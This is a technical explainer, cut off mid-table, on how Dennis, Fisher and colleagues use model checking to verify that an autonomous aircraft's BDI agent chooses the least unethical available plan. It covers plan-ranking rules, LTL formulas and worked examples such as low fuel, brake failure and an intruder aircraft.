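# Model checking whether an autonomous agent chooses an unethical plan when a better one is available

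## What is being checked, and why does it matter whether a better plan was available?

Model checking is a method for finding out whether a program, or a finite model of one, has a stated property in every possible run. It has mainly been used in hardware design, but since the early 2010s a group around Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, computer scientists at the University of Liverpool and later at Manchester, has applied it to the ethics of machine decisions. They try to prove that a program controlling an aircraft or robot without a human operator never chooses a harmful plan when a less harmful one is available.

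*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes an unmanned aircraft that receives a low-fuel warning and has to land. It can find no safe site, and a route planner offers three unsafe ones. The first is a field with overhead power lines, where the aircraft would risk damaging critical infrastructure, hitting objects on the ground and wrecking itself. The second is a field with people in it. The third is an empty public road, where infrastructure is again at risk. All three landings would also break the 500-feet rule on low flying. The aircraft chooses the road.

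In this work, an ethical concern is something the aircraft should avoid causing, such as hitting people. The aircraft may violate a concern only if every available alternative is at least as bad. Under this requirement, landing in the field full of people counts as a failure because the road was available, but landing on the road does not. A flat ban on violating ethical concerns couldn't distinguish between these choices. Every available landing violates some concern, so a program that picks the road would fail the check just as one that picks the field would.

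A plan is a course of action that the program can adopt to reach a goal. It is available, in the narrow sense used here, when the program knows of it, it applies in the present situation, and the program has not yet tried it for the present goal. The last condition matters in another of the 2013 scenarios, in which an intruder flies head-on at the unmanned aircraft and keeps coming. The aircraft turns right, as the rules require, and then left. When both turns fail, it heads back to base, at some risk of colliding with another aircraft. The left turn did not carry that risk, but it was no longer available because the aircraft had already tried it. The only other plan was an emergency landing, which carried the same risk and two further violations.

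### Vetoes and soft constraints

An older way to put ethics into an autonomous machine is to have it veto unethical actions. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) traces the first working system of this kind to Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech, who designed an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons. The governor intercepts the system's proposed actions. When a proposal involves lethal force, the governor represents the evidence about the situation in logical form and tests the proposal against prohibitions and obligations drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It blocks any action that violates a prohibition or leaves an obligation unfulfilled. The prohibitions are hard constraints, so military advantage cannot justify violating them. If the proposal passes, the governor looks for the weapon, targeting pattern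 and release position that best combine a likely hit with little collateral damage.

Hard constraints suit a machine for which doing nothing is acceptable, such as a drone that can fly on without firing. The aircraft that is low on fuel has to land, and a governor that vetoed all three landing sites would leave it to come down wherever its fuel ran out. Dennis and colleagues therefore moved the governor inside the decision program, where it acts before the program chooses a plan and finds the least bad plan instead of blocking bad ones. Ethical concerns become soft constraints, which the program may violate under stated conditions. An ethical policy ranks the concerns by how bad it is to violate each, and a further rule uses the ranking to compare whole plans. All the concerns apply at once, so the 500-feet rule still counts against a landing that also endangers people.

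The same paper takes an argument for the veto from Matteo Turilli. People can disregard an ethical rule and accept the punishment, but punishment means nothing to a machine, so the rule has to prevent the action beforehand. This is a good reason to build the limits in before the machine acts, but it does not show that the limits must be absolute, and they cannot be in the landing case.

### An agent with readable reasons

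Proving that a program chose the least bad plan requires knowing which plans it had and what it believed about its situation. Many autonomous programs keep no record of either. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) note in *Verifying autonomous systems* that neural networks can act autonomously, but that the reasons for their actions are often opaque. Their work uses BDI agents, programs that make decisions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions.

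The beliefs are the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, and *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) notes that they may be partial or wrong. The desires are the agent's goals, and the intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. These terms come from philosophy, but in a program they refer to data. A belief is a formula in a store that a programmer can read.

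Fisher and colleagues illustrate a plan with an agent that has the goal "eat". The plan applies only if the agent believes that it has money and no food. Its steps are to adopt the goal of getting to the shop, buy food, adopt the goal of getting home, eat, and add the belief that it has eaten. If the agent wrongly believes that it has money, the plan can still apply, but it will fail when the agent tries to buy food.

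*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) gives a textbook account of the full BDI cycle, in which the agent updates its beliefs, generates candidate desires, keeps the achievable ones as intentions, and arrives at a plan to execute. In Gwendolen, the BDI programming language that the Liverpool group used, when an event such as a new goal or perception occurs, the interpreter collects every plan that responds to it and whose condition fits the agent's beliefs. It selects one, turns it into an intention, and works through the steps while checking for new perceptions. A programmer has usually written all the plans beforehand.

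The agent applies ethical reasoning when it selects a plan. For the landing case, Dennis and colleagues extended Gwendolen into a language named Ethan, which tracks the plans the agent has already tried and picks the most ethical of those that remain. When none remain, the agent requests new plans from an outside planner, which annotates each one with a list of the ethical concerns it risks violating. The ethical reasoning is meant for emergencies, and the agent's ordinary plans carry no annotation because the designers assume that earlier verification has shown them to be acceptable.

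### Every run instead of a sample

A state of such an agent consists of all its beliefs, goals and intentions at one moment. A run is a sequence of states beginning with the initial state. Each later state results from the one before through a step of the program or the arrival of new information. One program has many runs because information may or may not arrive.

Testing covers only some of an agent's possible runs. An agent with ten yes-or-no perceptions can face 1,024 combinations of input at a single moment, so a tester who tries fifty has covered about a twentieth of them, and later moments add more. Model checking covers every run by following both continuations wherever a sensor might or might not report something, and checking the property along each. If the property holds in every run, the result is a proof about that program within the finite range of inputs. If it fails in any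 run, the model checker returns that run as a counterexample, and the programmer can see what the agent believed when the failure occurred.

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, recall a version of the landing problem from their 2016 journal paper with four possible sites: the three above and an empty field, where landing violates nothing. They had the model checker go through every combination of available sites, at most sixteen, and confirmed that the aircraft lands on the road only when the empty field is unavailable.

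Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), the tool used in these studies, checks the agent program itself. Many other model checkers work on a simplified model that someone must first write by hand, so their proofs are only as reliable as the model is accurate. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) count checking the program directly among AJPF's main benefits, along with checking off-line, which avoids slowing the agent in operation.

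The property has to be a formula. AJPF uses linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about a single run over time, and adds operators for the contents of the agent's mind. Three symbols are enough to read most of the published formulas:

- □p means "always p". For example, □(taxiing → clearance): whenever the aircraft is taxiing, it has clearance.
- ◇p means "eventually p". For example, ◇landed: at some moment in the run the aircraft has landed.
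- B(p) means "the agent believes p". For example, B(fuel_low): the agent believes that its fuel is low.

The position of the box changes what a formula means. □(taxiing → clearance) requires an aircraft to have clearance whenever it is taxiing, while taxiing → □clearance requires an aircraft that is taxiing now to have clearance from now on. The symbols can also be combined. An inspection robot satisfies ◇B(at_goal) if, in every run, it eventually believes that it has reached its goal, whether or not it has.

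### Why check only the agent?

This gap between what the agent believes and what is true is deliberate. An autonomous aircraft typically has hardware at the bottom, control software such as an autopilot above it, and the agent on top. The control software makes continuous small adjustments to hold a course, while the agent makes occasional large decisions, such as where to land. Positions and speeds in the control layer can take too many values, possibly infinitely many, for an exhaustive search to cover. The agent rarely handles such numbers. It either receives an alert that some threshold has been reached or doesn't, and it picks from a finite set of plans. Fisher and colleagues therefore propose model checking for the agent, mathematical analysis and simulation for the control software, and testing in real surroundings for the hardware.

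The agent's decisions are triggered by perceptions, so the check still has to include a source of them. The real environment is everything outside the agent program that sends it perceptions and receives its actions. The checkers replace this with an environment that supplies every combination of inputs. The proof then doesn't require a theory of how the world behaves, but covering every combination increases the number of states to search.

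The verification covers the choices an agent makes given its beliefs. *Verifying autonomous systems* gives the example of a robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake. The verified property is □(B(can_leave) → (B(found) ∨ B(area_empty))), which means that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. If a survivor lies under rubble where the sensors cannot detect them, the robot may leave without violating this property. In another example, nobody can prove that a satellite stays on its path, since a broken fuel line may knock it off. The group did prove that once the satellite's agent believes the satellite has left the path, the agent forms the intention to return.

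*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) argues that the crucial thing to establish is that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. Fisher and colleagues give two reasons for verifying the agent's choices rather than their outcomes. The first is that no model of the real world is exact, so nobody can say for certain what an action will bring about. The second is that people judge one another by the same standard, and consider someone to have behaved safely if they weighed all the information they had and competently took the safest option, even if it ended badly. The first reason is hard to dispute. The second makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because people also blame each other for not looking before they act, and a proof about choices doesn't show how carefully the agent formed its beliefs. Fisher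 and colleagues treat the accuracy of those beliefs as a matter for separate analysis.

### From the Rules of the Air to ethical concerns

The approach grew out of aircraft certification. The maker of a manned aircraft has to show that the machine is safe, but can leave the pilot's competence to the licensing authority. When software replaces the pilot, the maker also has to answer for the software's decisions. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), Webster, Fisher and colleagues used the Rules of the Air, which pilots in Britain must follow, as a written standard for good decisions and tried to prove that a program obeys them.

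The regulations ran to some 15,000 words, and many were too vague to express in logic, so the team chose three clear rules: aircraft meeting head-on each turn right, aircraft near an aerodrome turn left unless told otherwise, and no aircraft taxies without permission. A simple controller made of if-then rules passed all three within milliseconds in SPIN, a general-purpose model checker. A BDI agent with 44 plans also passed them in AJPF, where each rule took minutes or hours to check. The team then planted a bug by removing the priority of collision avoidance over navigation, so that the aircraft would start turning right to avoid oncoming traffic and then turn left to follow its route. AJPF found the bug when it checked the head-on rule.

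That rule is still in force, in *SERA.3210 Right-of-way* from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). But if the oncoming aircraft banks to its left, it moves to the other pilot's right. A pilot who obeyed the rule and turned right would steer into its path, so a sensible pilot turns left. Pilots call this airmanship, and the law allows it. Under the CAA's *SERA.2010 Responsibilities*, the pilot in command may depart from the rules when safety makes it absolutely necessary. When Webster and colleagues gave their agent this judgement, it could no longer satisfy the formula for the head-on rule. They had to replace that formula with separate ones for an oncoming aircraft that intends to turn right, one that intends to turn left, and one whose intention is unknown. The agent satisfied all of them.

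Rewriting the formula works only for exceptions that somebody has thought of. To cover the rest, Dennis and colleagues stopped listing exceptions in 2013 and looked for a single requirement that would apply to every case. They ranked violations of the Rules of the Air alongside harm to people and damage to property. Their introduction gives a first version of the requirement, that an unmanned aircraft should "never choose to do something dangerous unless it has no other option". Taken literally, this is too weak for the landing case, where every option is dangerous and any of them would satisfy the wording. Comparing the chosen option with the alternatives fixes this problem.

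Later summaries keep this comparison between plans. In 2018, Dennis and Fisher wrote of the 2016 journal paper that the agent chose a plan that violated some principle only because all its other options were worse. "At least as bad" is safer wording, since two plans can tie. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes the achievement as a proof that an agent selects the most ethical plan available according to a specified policy. The policy matters because the agent chooses its actions but not the concerns or their ranking, so whoever writes the policy also decides what "worse" means.

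## How does an agent decide which plan is the least unethical?

An Ethan agent normally compares plans on ethical grounds only after its ordinary plans have run out and an outside planner has supplied annotated ones. It then chooses among them by a fixed rule.

### The reasoning cycle

Most of the time an Ethan agent does what any Gwendolen agent does. The additions that Dennis and colleagues made in 2013 take effect when a step calls for a new plan, usually because the agent has adopted a goal. The agent then proceeds as follows:

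1. It collects every plan that responds to the goal and whose condition fits its present beliefs.
2. It strikes out the plans it has already used for this goal.
3. If any remain, it adopts the most ethical one and records that it has done so.
4. If none remain, it asks an external planner for new plans, adds them to its store for this goal, and starts again.

The record holds the plan's identifier and the values assigned to its variables. If a plan of the form "follow route R" has failed with one route, the agent should therefore still be able to try it with another.

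If the agent has run a plan and still has the goal, it tries another plan without working out why the first one failed. This keeps an aircraft from repeatedly turning right in front of an intruder that matches every turn. But a plan can fail for a temporary reason, such as a gust of wind, and the agent will not return to it for the same goal even if every remaining plan is worse. A proof that no better plan was available does not cover such a plan, because the agent treats it as unavailable after one failed attempt.

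The agent sends the planner its goal and the concerns relevant to the situation, but not how those concerns are ranked. Dennis and colleagues considered sending the whole policy so that the planner could pick the best plan, but decided against it because this would reveal the aircraft's policy to the planner. They call that undesirable in some cases, without specifying which. Keeping the ranking in the agent also has an advantage they do not mention. The planner only has to predict what a route might hit, and the agent chooses between routes inside the program that the model checker searches. If the planner did the ranking, a proof about the agent would no longer cover that choice.

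The group developed the scenarios from discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. For each scenario, they hard-coded a stand-in that returned a few fixed plans with fixed annotations, rather than building a general planner. The experiments therefore show what the agent does with annotations, but not how a real planner would produce them.

### General concerns and their forms in context

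Whether a movement violates a concern depends on where the aircraft is. Moving ten metres to the left may injure someone when the aircraft is on the ground but is probably harmless in the air. Dennis and colleagues therefore distinguish general ("formal") concerns from the "substantive" forms these take in a particular context. They rank four general concerns from most to least serious: harming people, harming animals, damaging the aircraft itself and damaging property.

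In the prototype, a context is a phase of flight, such as taxiing, take-off or landing. Dennis and colleagues assume that the designers know all the contexts and that the aircraft is in only one at a time. This lets them leave the general concerns out of the program and include only the context-specific ones. Each entry in the policy has three parts: a context, an outcome that would violate a general concern in that context, and a rank. The rank is a whole number starting at 1, and higher numbers mean worse violations.

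Dennis and Fisher restated the definitions in 2024 and made some details explicit. A concern covers what the agent allows to happen as well as what it causes. Two concerns may share a rank. Every policy also contains a dummy concern that no plan can violate, which marks any real violation as worse than none.

The context-specific ranking is supposed to refine the general one, but in the published examples it sometimes contradicts it. The general ranking treats damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to property. In the brake-failure and low-fuel examples, damage to the aircraft has rank 1, which makes it less serious than damage to airport hardware in one and to critical infrastructure in the other. The brake-failure policy also treats hitting a manned aircraft as worse than hitting people on the ground, although both come under harming people. That order is sensible, because an airliner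 may carry hundreds of people, but it doesn't follow from the general ranking, so somebody had to decide it. In 2018 Dennis and Fisher used Ethan's separate entries for people and aircraft to illustrate how little anyone understands about what makes a suitable concern.

This step is necessary because the general concerns are too coarse on their own. In the 2024 retelling of the landing problem, Dennis and Fisher annotate the plans with only the four general concerns. Landing in the field with power lines and landing on the empty road then each violate only the property concern, so they rank equally, whereas the more detailed annotations of 2013 make the road the less unethical choice.

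*Principles2Plan* (2025) describes a system meant to make it easier to turn general principles into rules for a particular planning problem. A language model drafts the rules, then a person adds, removes and corrects rules and sets their priorities before the system produces a plan.

### The plan order

Dennis and colleagues want the agent to favour plans that violate the fewest concerns "both in number and in gravity". Their plan order puts gravity first, so a plan that violates several slight concerns ranks above one that violates a single grave concern.

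To compare two plans, the agent starts at the highest rank in the policy and counts how many concerns of that rank each plan violates. If the counts differ, the plan with the lower count is less unethical, regardless of any violations at lower ranks. If the counts are equal, the agent moves down one rank and counts again. Two plans with equal counts at every rank are equally ethical.

In symbols, let n(p, k) be the number of concerns of rank k in the annotation of plan p. Then p is less unethical than q when there is a rank k such that

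n(p, k) < n(q, k), and n(p, m) = n(q, m) for every rank m > k.

This rule corrects an error in Definition 1 of the 2013 paper, which counts plan 1 as more ethical than plan 2 if either of two conditions is met. As printed, condition 1 requires plan 2 to violate a concern that outranks every concern plan 2 violates, which is impossible because no concern outranks itself. The printed S2 should be S1, so that the comparison is with the concerns plan 1 violates.

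Condition 2 is ambiguous. It requires plan 1 to violate fewer concerns of some rank than plan 2 does, and for each graver concern plan 1 violates, it requires plan 2 to violate "exactly one" concern of the same rank. This is presumably meant to pair off the graver violations, but taken literally it leads to a contradiction. Suppose plan 1 violates two concerns of rank 4 and one of rank 1, while plan 2 violates one of rank 4 and two of rank 1. By this wording, plan 1 is more ethical because it has fewer violations at rank 1, and for each of its rank-4 violations plan 2 has exactly one. But plan 2 is also more ethical, because it has fewer violations at rank 4 and neither plan violates anything graver. Comparing the number of violations at each rank, starting with the gravest, makes plan 2 the more ethical.

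Neither fault affects the published examples. No plan in them violates two concerns of the same rank, and condition 2 already covers the case that condition 1 was meant for, because a plan with no violation at the top rank has fewer there than a plan with one. The corrected rule gives the same result as the one *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) defines for robots, which counts the values a plan satisfies at each level instead of those it violates. *Formal Raising* uses a similar rule and reports ties.

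The group's later summaries are looser. Dennis and Slavkovik write in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* that Ethan prefers plans that violate lower-priority concerns and, when the priorities are the same, the plan that violates the fewest concerns. Dennis's lecture slides, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, give a version that ignores the concerns both plans violate and compares each plan's worst remaining violation. If those are equally bad, the plan with more violations in total is worse. Dennis (2023) repeats this version in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*.

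Counting total violations instead of comparing plans rank by rank can reverse the result. Suppose plan A violates one concern of rank 4 and one of rank 3, while plan B violates a different concern of rank 4, one of rank 2 and one of rank 1. Rank by rank, B is better because it has no violation at rank 3. By total, A is better because it has two violations and B has three. Before proving that an agent picks the least unethical plan, one has to choose which of these rules defines "least unethical". The program itself can be inspected. According to *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis, 2024), its code still ships with the group's software under the name ethical_gwen, though the manual does not document it.

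### Brake failure

An unmanned aircraft is lining up on a runway for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. There are lights along both edges of the runway, and an airport worker has strayed onto the ground to the right. The agent's ordinary plans for getting and following a take-off route apply only if it believes that all is well. When it learns of the brake failure, it no longer believes this, so it has no plan left and calls the planner.

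The policy for this context ranks damage to the agent's own aircraft at 1, a collision with airport hardware at 2, a collision with people at 3 and a collision with a manned aircraft at 4. The planner returns three routes:

- Turn left, with violations at ranks {1, 2}.
- Turn right, with violations at ranks {1, 3}.
- Continue straight on, with a violation at rank {4}.

At rank 4, going straight on has one violation and the two turns have none, so both turns are better. At rank 3, turning right has one violation and turning left has none, so the aircraft turns left. It does so even though turning left violates two concerns in total and going straight on violates only one, because the plans are compared one rank at a time and not by their total violations.

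The annotation for the right turn looks incomplete. The runway has lights on that side too, so the list should probably include rank 2. Adding it would not change the choice here, but a wrong annotation can in other cases.

The paper's code listing for this example numbers the ranks the other way round, with 4 for the agent's own aircraft and 1 for the manned one. Under the plan order, those numbers would give {4, 3} for turning left, {4, 2} for turning right and {1} for going straight on, so the agent's aircraft would continue towards the manned one. The paper's definition, its account of the three scenarios and its other policy listing all use higher numbers for worse violations.

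### Low fuel

The landing case described earlier has a policy with five ranks. This table shows how many concerns of each rank the agent would violate by landing at each of the three sites.

| Landing site | 5: people | 4: critical infrastructure | 3: objects on the ground | 2: 500-feet rule | 1: own aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field with power lines | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Field with people | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
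| Empty public road | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Two rows are compared like whole numbers, by the first digit that differs. The row is 01010 for the road, 01111 for the field with power lines and 10010 for the field with people. The road has the smallest number, so the agent lands there. The field with people is ruled out at rank 5, where only it has a 1. The other two sites tie at rank 4, and the field with power lines is ruled out at rank 3, where it has a 1 and the road has a 0.

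If the road is blocked, the same order leads the agent to land among the power lines, even though that plan violates four concerns and landing among people violates two.

### How large, and how likely?

Dennis and colleagues say that their plan order reflects only whether a plan violates a concern, not to what degree. Choosing a field with one person in it and choosing one with a crowd both violate the rank-5 concern once. If their other annotations match, the two plans tie, and the definition gives the agent no reason to avoid the crowd.

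Designers of self-driving cars have a remedy that keeps the ranking. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) introduced the rulebook, a ranked set of rules, each with a way of scoring violations. In an example from *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a car that strays up to one metre into the next lane can get a score of one metre against the rule to stay in its lane. A landing aircraft could score the rank-5 concern by the number of people in the field, but it would need a planner that can count them.

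The planner lists the concerns that a plan *risks* violating but ignores how likely each violation is, so a remote risk counts as much as a near certainty. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) includes Ethan's order over plans among the approaches that assume determinism, meaning that each action has one known outcome.

In their main example, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and will not get more for two hours. If he waits, he has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour, so he survives both hours with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. He could instead take insulin from his neighbour Carla's house without her permission. Then both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1.

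Suppose an Ethan agent had to choose for Hal, with death at rank 2 and theft at rank 1. Waiting risks a death, so its annotation is {2}. Stealing adds a theft to the risk of a death, so its annotation is {2, 1}. The plans tie at rank 2, and waiting wins at rank 1 because it involves no theft. But the probability that somebody dies is 0.84 if Hal waits and 0.4 if he steals. The agent would accept more than twice the chance of a death to avoid a theft. A model checker would confirm that this choice is correct under the plan order.

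Kolker and colleagues propose a method that uses the probabilities of outcomes to evaluate each decision in hindsight, considering every outcome it might have. An outcome gives grounds for regret if it violates a moral theory, another action could have avoided that violation, and that other action was less likely to cause it. The method picks the action with the lowest probability of such regret. An unlucky result therefore does not count against a decision that took the smaller risk.

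Ethan's designers knew about this gap. In 2018, Dennis and Fisher listed as an open question how far concerns need annotations for severity and uncertainty, and in 2023 Dennis still listed risk and uncertainty among the topics for future work.

### Why rank concerns instead of adding them up?

Under the plan order, no number of lesser violations outweighs one graver violation. Because the method also doesn't account for likelihood, it can produce strange choices. If a single walker at the far edge of a field is enough for the planner to list the rank-5 concern, the aircraft will bring down a power line to avoid a very small risk of hitting that person, even if the line supplies a hospital.

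An alternative is to score each violation by how bad it is and add up the scores, but Kolker and colleagues object that this sets a rate of exchange between harms. If an injury counts for −10 and a death for −100, ten injuries are as bad as one death, which they say does not match intuition. Different numbers would change the rate but not remove it. Adding up the ranks in the low-fuel example causes the same problem. The field with power lines comes to 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 and the field with people to 5 + 2 = 7, so with the road blocked the aircraft would land on the people.

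This is a fair objection to carelessly chosen numbers, but it supports strict ranking less than it seems to. If death always ranks above injury, then one death is worse than ten thousand serious injuries, which many people would find at least as hard to accept. Intuitively, it seems that enough serious injuries would be as bad as a death, but that it would take many more than ten.

Giving up ranks would be worse. Grandi and colleagues consider a robot that has two values, not killing humans and not leaving the door open, and cannot satisfy both. If it tries to satisfy as many values as possible, it has no reason to put not killing humans first. They conclude that some values should only break ties between plans that do equally well on more important ones.

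Dennis and Slavkovik trace Ethan's approach to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that no absolute moral theory is possible and instead proposed a set of duties, such as keeping faith and not injuring others. Ross called them prima facie duties because each binds a person unless a weightier one conflicts with it. He left the weighing to judgement in each case, and the programmers added the fixed ranking.

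The better arguments for ranking concerns are practical. Dennis and Fisher doubt that anyone can capture human well-being in a function for a machine to maximise. They also reject optimising several quantities at once, because that makes the agent's reasoning harder to follow and to verify. Ranks help with both. When the agent lands on the road, it can explain its choice with two comparisons, one decided at rank 5 and the other at rank 3. A policy with five concerns allows only 2⁵ = 32 different annotations for a plan, so a model checker can try them all. Scores that can take any value would first have to be reduced to a finite set.

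There is some evidence on how well ranked rules match what people want, though it comes from driving rather than emergencies. *ScenicRules* (2026) tested a ranked set of driving rules on 92 scenarios in which people had said which of two trajectories they preferred. The rules matched these preferences about 80% of the time, close to the median annotator's rate of about 84% in matching the group's overall preference. Rankings adjusted to each scenario did better than a single ranking for all of them. Any such adjustment should bring some improvement, but the result still supports Ethan's use of a separate policy for each context.

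### When two concerns have no known ranking

Separate policies cause problems when contexts overlap. Dennis and colleagues give an abstract example. In one context, concern φ1 has rank 1 and φ2 has rank 2. In another, φ1 has rank 1 and φ3 has rank 2. If the aircraft is in both contexts at once, the policies establish that φ2 and φ3 are each worse than φ1. The agent still cannot determine whether a plan that violates φ2 is better than one that violates φ3, because their ranks belong to different scales. The two policies could also contradict each other. Dennis and colleagues say that the plan order would need to be extended to handle both situations, and they leave this to future work.

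They also sketch a way to handle contexts the designers did not foresee. A second agent, perhaps one responsible for an airfield, would represent the context. On arrival, the aircraft would send this agent its general concerns and receive a list of what counts as violating them there. The aircraft would not send its ranking, which it also withholds from the planner. This works only if both agents interpret the general concerns in the same way.

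In a rulebook, one rule can rank strictly above another, two rules can share a rank, or they can be incomparable. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives avoiding collisions and using turn signals correctly as an example of two rules with a clear order. A policy like Ethan's can't treat concerns as incomparable, because it assigns every concern a number on one scale.

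The plan order counts concerns of the same rank equally, so violating one concern of rank 2 is better than violating any two others of that rank. Grandi and colleagues define a more cautious alternative, which compares two plans at the first level where they differ. One plan is better only if it satisfies every value at that level that the other satisfies, and at least one more. If each plan satisfies a value that the other does not, neither is better.

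Missing rankings also affect the requirement that a model checker should prove. "No available plan was better" and "every available plan was at least as bad" are equivalent only when the ranking is complete. If an agent in the two overlapping contexts violates φ2 when it could have violated φ3, it meets the first requirement but not the second, because the policy does not rank the two violations against each other. When φ2 and φ3 are the only choices, no agent could meet the second requirement, so a policy with gaps has to be checked against the first.

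## How is the requirement written as a formula, and what do the published formulas prove?

Suppose two aircraft, both low on fuel, land on an empty public road. One had no other site, while the other could have used an empty field. Only the second aircraft breaks the requirement, but the logs of their actions would be identical: fuel low, approach to the road, landed. An LTL formula is true or false of a single run. If the states of a run contain only what the aircraft did, any LTL formula true of one landing is also true of the other, so none can express the requirement.

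Kfoury's university course handout *Model-Checking* (2018) gives the general facts behind this. LTL cannot express that something is possible, for example that the agent could have landed elsewhere. If every run of a smaller system is also a run of a larger one, any LTL formula that holds for the larger system holds for the smaller one. Two systems with the same runs therefore satisfy the same LTL formulas.

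Switching to a branching-time logic, which can express possibilities, would not be enough. A formula can refer to a possibility only if the model has a branch for it, and an agent program has no branches for plans the agent rejects. As Dennis explains in the 2024 manual, BDI languages generally contain no randomness. Runs branch where several agents may act in a different order or different information may arrive. If an aircraft always prefers landing on the road to landing in the field, the model has no run in which it lands in the field when both are available.

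The solution is to keep LTL and record the available options in the state. If the state at the moment of choice records whether the field was available, the two landings are different runs, and a formula can be true of one and false of the other.

### Recording the options

A Gwendolen agent's interpreter empties the set of applicable plans when it adopts one of them.

AJPF's property language has no operator for that set in any case. Its operators cover what an agent believes, its goals, its intentions, the last action that changed the environment, and what is perceptible there. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* gives the example B(found_human) → ◇(B(is_free) ∨ I(make_free)), where I stands for "intends". If a robot believes it has found a trapped human, then eventually it either believes the human is free or intends to free them. The language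 has nothing similar for plans or for the concerns they violate, so Dennis and colleagues changed Ethan to store this information as beliefs:

- applicable(P): plan P applies in the present situation.
- already_tried(P): the agent has already tried P for the present goal.
- ethics_of(P, φ): the annotation of P includes the concern φ.
- concern(φ): the plan the agent has currently selected violates φ.

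Each operator also takes only one simple statement, as in B(fuel_low), and the language has no way to write "for every plan", so a rule inside the agent program has to cover all the plans. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes how this works. An agent can have rules in the style of Prolog, a logic programming language, which derive new beliefs from stored ones. To evaluate B(p), AJPF uses the agent's own reasoning to check whether p follows. A formula can therefore refer to a belief that the agent has never stored but can derive.

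For the ethical requirement, the derived belief is others_violate(L), where L is a list of concerns. The rules define it in three steps:

1. A plan is untried if it is applicable and the agent has not already tried it.
2. A plan violates the list L if its annotation includes at least one concern in L.
3. others_violate(L) holds if the agent can find no untried plan that leaves all of L unviolated.

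For example, others_violate([φ3, φ4]) means that every untried plan violates φ3, φ4 or both. Ethan records each plan as it selects it, so the selected plan should no longer count as untried. Even if it still counted, the published formulas would have the same truth values, because each list includes a concern that the selected plan violates.

### The intruder aircraft

Dennis and colleagues verified their formulas on the scenario of the intruder that keeps coming. When the sensor reports the intruder, the agent switches from the cruise phase to an emergency avoidance phase and adopts the goal of avoiding a collision. It counts this goal as achieved once the sensor stops reporting the intruder. Its only ordinary plan is to turn right, and when that fails, the planner returns three more plans. The table shows which of the four relevant concerns each plan risks violating.

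| Plan | φ1: turn-right rule (rank 2) | φ2: 500-feet rule (rank 2) | φ3: hitting objects on the ground (rank 3) | φ4: hitting an aircraft (rank 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | yes | no | no | no |
| Return to base | no | no | no | yes |
| Emergency landing | no | yes | yes | yes |

Under the plan order, turning left is the least unethical plan because it violates nothing above rank 2. The other two plans tie at rank 4, but returning to base is better at rank 3. The agent should therefore turn left, then return to base if that fails, and attempt the emergency landing last.

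The four verified formulas are:

- □(B(concern(φ1)) → B(others_violate([φ1, φ2, φ3, φ4])))
- □(B(concern(φ2)) → B(others_violate([φ2, φ3, φ4])))
- □(B(concern(φ3)) → B(others_violate([φ3, φ4])))
- □(B(concern(φ4)) → B(others_violate([φ4])))

For example, the formula for φ4 means that whenever the agent has selected a plan that risks hitting an aircraft, every untried plan also risks hitting one.

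During the check, the intruder could appear or disappear at any point, so any of the plans could succeed or fail. All four formulas held. Verifying each one took 21 to 25 seconds and involved 54 states, on a 3.06 GHz iMac with 4 GB of memory. This is a very small search, with three fixed plans, and Dennis and colleagues do not settle how the approach scales.

These formulas depend on the record of tried plans. If the rule also counted plans that had already failed, φ4 would be false when the agent headed back to base after the left turn, even though the agent had made the right choice.

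According to Dennis and colleagues, the four formulas together mean that if the chosen plan violates some concern, every other available plan violates one that is equally severe or worse. The list for φ2 does not quite fit this explanation, because it omits φ1, which has the same rank. If the planner also offered a low pass under the intruder that broke only the 500-feet rule, this plan would tie with turning left, and the agent could properly choose either. But if it chose the low pass first, the φ2 formula would fail, because turning left violates none of φ2, φ3 and φ4. Adding φ1 to the list corrects this. The omission does not affect the published result.

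### Two faulty agents

One way to test how much the formulas prove is to apply them to agents that choose badly. Dennis and colleagues do not report such a test, but their plans and rules are simple enough to work through by hand.

In the first example, an agent returns to base before it has tried turning left. It risks a mid-air collision, when turning left would only have broken a rule about which way to turn. At that moment concern(φ4) is true. The left turn is untried and does not violate φ4, so others_violate([φ4]) is false. The φ4 formula therefore fails, and the model checker would return this run as a counterexample.

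An agent could correctly turn left first but then attempt the emergency landing before trying to return to base. This breaks the plan order, but the model checker would find no error. The landing violates φ2, φ3 and φ4, so the formulas for those three concerns apply. The only untried plan is returning to base, which violates φ4, and φ4 is in all three lists, so all three formulas hold. The φ1 formula held when the agent turned left.

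An agent can try the three plans in six orders. The table shows which formulas hold for each order, in runs where each plan fails and the agent tries the next.

| Order of attempts | φ1 formula | φ2 formula | φ3 formula | φ4 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, base, landing (correct) | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Left, landing, base | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Base, left, landing | holds | holds | holds | fails |
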